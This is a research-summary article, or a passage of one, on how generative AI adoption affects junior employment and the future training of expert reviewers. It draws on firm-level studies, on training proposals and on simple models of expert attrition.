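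Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of their 281,000 firms had done so. Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. Within six quarters, it had fallen by about 9 percent at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. They again found a fall of about 9 percent when they compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm equally.

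Firms could still train juniors well if they gave the remaining ones harder work, but Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of this in job advertisements. After 2023, firms that adopted AI cut junior tasks that AI can do, but didn't measurably replace them with tasks that seniors used to do.

The fall in hiring began in early 2023, before AI could have taken over much of the work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected to automate soon. If they overestimated AI, some of the hiring may come back.

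### How much of the fall is due to AI?

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), lists three other things that happened at the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and two papers find that hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall after that but before ChatGPT's release. Many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Remote work makes it harder for juniors to learn on the job, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced people.

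Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. Young people's employment fell by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed group. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates doesn't change this gap, and adjusting for remote work narrows it to between 15 and 17 points. Excluding technology firms makes little difference.

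Pandemic hiring can explain more of the fall. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall may just undo the boom, but the other 17 took employment well below its earlier relative level.

Education is the hardest explanation to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate falls by half, to about 9 points. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at knowledge people learn from courses and textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap.

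The size of the nationwide fall is also uncertain. In a large government survey, young people's employment fell only 2 points more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The ADP data show a 13-point gap over the same period.

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), written at the Federal Reserve Board, finds that the number of coders of all ages in the United States grew by almost 5 percent a year before ChatGPT and by about 1 percent a year afterward. To check whether the slowdown came from the industries that employ coders, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if coders had stayed the same share of each industry's workforce. Relative to that number, annual growth was still about 3 percentage points lower after ChatGPT than before. Something therefore affected coders in particular,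 but the study can't show that it was AI, and it doesn't separate juniors from seniors.

Some evidence suggests that AI leads firms to hire more. *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* reports that firms using Copilot were 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mostly because of entry-level hires. In Kharazian and colleagues' data on AI spending, entry-level employment also grew at firms that used AI heavily. SIEPR, however, cites Danish data in which AI changed people's tasks without affecting employment or pay.

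Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,425 large firms that already used GitHub's business software. A simple comparison suggested that Copilot raised employment of software engineers by 1.8 percent, but the firms that adopted it had been growing faster before they bought it. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI tools.

To avoid this problem, they used the dates when each firm's GitHub contract came up for review. Firms and GitHub had set these dates before Copilot's business version existed, and each review gave GitHub a chance to sell it. Firms with earlier reviews therefore tended to adopt Copilot sooner, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

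A year after the review, adoption was 19 percentage points higher and technical hiring was about 8 percent lower. If only the firms that adopted because of the review changed their hiring, their technical hiring fell by about 36 percent and their hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45 percent. Hiring didn't change for accountants, whose work Copilot doesn't help with, or for junior computer infrastructure staff, whose work involves less coding.

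This is the best evidence that AI itself reduces junior hiring, but the estimates are very imprecise. Technical hiring could have fallen by 3 to 65 percent, and junior software hiring by 1 to 85 percent. Total technical employment didn't change detectably within a year, and the people these firms didn't hire may have found jobs elsewhere. If they did, the effect on training in Ide's model would depend on whether they found equally good mentors, which employment figures don't measure.

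### Do juniors learn to judge AI's work?

Fewer juniors could still produce enough experts if each one learned faster. The customer-support agents in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study seem to have learned from their AI assistant. But AI can also hinder learning. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to AI did better while they had it but worse on exams without it.

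Judging AI's advice also seems to take knowledge that novices don't have yet. SIEPR describes an experiment in which researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant. The less skilled ones earned less than similar entrepreneurs without it, because they followed generic advice that didn't suit their businesses. The more skilled ones picked out the suggestions that suited theirs.

These results show whether people worked faster or passed an exam, which is only indirect evidence of whether they would notice a wrong answer. A firm could test this directly by having some new hires do routine work with AI and others without it for a year, then asking both groups to check the same AI output with planted errors. Rousse and Scapini, in the *Journal of Expertise*, expect that experts will increasingly judge work they couldn't do themselves. If they can do this, juniors may not need to master every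 routine task before checking AI work.

### Ways to train people without routine work

Giving juniors an AI assistant probably won't be enough to train them. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), which is about software engineers, argues that firms have to design junior training deliberately. It recommends small, specific tasks chosen to help people develop, and compulsory university courses that AI can't complete for the student. It also cites nuclear power, where American rules require licensed operators to practice regularly in simulators for emergencies they rarely face at work.

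*Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, criticizes several new programs for teaching people to use AI without teaching them the underlying craft. The British government's free AI training is one of them. Someone who can write good prompts but has never edited a film may not see why an AI-edited scene doesn't work.

Firms could also have juniors review AI work before an expert does. The junior would write down a verdict, the expert would check the work without seeing that verdict, and the two would discuss any disagreements. If they disagreed on five of 20 outputs a week, discussing each for ten minutes would take 50 minutes of the expert's time. This would teach the junior what an expert notices, but it wouldn't save the expert time until the junior was good enough to review some work alone. Rotating juniors through different teams, as Catalini and colleagues recommend,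 would show them more kinds of errors but leave them less time to learn each team's work.

Having juniors practice without AI reduces output, but perhaps by less than managers fear. If AI doubles what a junior produces in a day, a five-day week with one AI-free day yields nine pre-AI days' worth of work instead of ten. That is still far more than the five the junior produced before AI, and the junior spends a fifth of the week working without it.

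Rayo told Kellogg Insight that trainees could cover the cost of their training by agreeing to work for lower pay afterward, or governments could offer grants or loans, but he considers both options expensive. He prefers better education, especially in general principles that help people direct AI and judge its output, so that graduates start above AI's level. This would move part of the cost from firms to universities and students, and would work less well for tacit knowledge.

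### How long a shortage would take to show

A firm that stops hiring juniors still has the ones it hired earlier, so it may not notice a shortage of experts for years. In Raymond and Dillon's data, junior technical workers have about 5 years of potential experience on average, and more senior ones have about 9.5. Suppose a firm has 100 experts, 5 percent of them leave each year, and juniors take five years to become experts. The table shows how many experts the firm would have after a lasting cut in junior hiring.

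| Years after the cut | Hiring down 20% | Hiring down 50% | No junior hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 95 | 89 | 77 |
| 15 | 92 | 80 | 60 |
| 20 | 89 | 73 | 46 |

On this timetable, the hiring cuts that began in 2023 would start to reduce the number of experts around 2028, and even a 20 percent cut would not become obvious until the 2030s. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, was also thinking ten years ahead when he called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard." The delay would be longer in professions where people take longer to become experts.

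Growing demand for checking could cause a shortage much earlier. If the work that needs an expert's check grows by 5 percent a year, a firm needs 28 percent more expert time after five years, before the hiring cut has reduced its number of experts. An early shortage of reviewers would therefore be weak evidence that training had failed.

In a model by Friebel and colleagues, firms stop hiring juniors when AI makes people more productive, because the existing seniors can do more of the work. Few people then rise to replace the seniors who leave. Once seniors run short, firms hire a large group of juniors, which may later leave them with too many seniors. People who start their careers during the freeze become a "lost cohort" with little chance to learn, while the next group benefits from the shortage. In this case, firms eventually return to their old ratio of juniors to seniors.

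The ratio changes permanently if AI helps juniors learn faster. In the model, a stable firm needs

d_h/((1 − d_l) × q)

juniors per senior, where d_h and d_l are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave each period, and q is the chance that a junior learns enough to become a senior. If all three are 10 percent, the firm needs 1.1 juniors per senior. If AI doubles q, it needs only 0.56. A firm with half as many juniors might therefore still produce enough experts, so a fall in junior hiring doesn't prove that a shortage is coming. The model counts a junior as trained once they have learned the job, and a firm would still need to find out whether they can recognize AI's mistakes.

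A single firm can also hire experts from its competitors, but that moves the shortage to those competitors. Hiring from outside works badly when reviewers need to know the firm's own code or clients. When Friebel and colleagues assume that seniors are more productive at the firm that trained them, firms promote only from within, and a break in junior hiring lowers the firms' value.

AI may be able to do much more of the checking by the time juniors trained today would become experts. A firm that stops training juniors is in effect betting on this. If AI improves more slowly than that, the firm will need at least five years to train replacements and will have fewer experts left to teach them.
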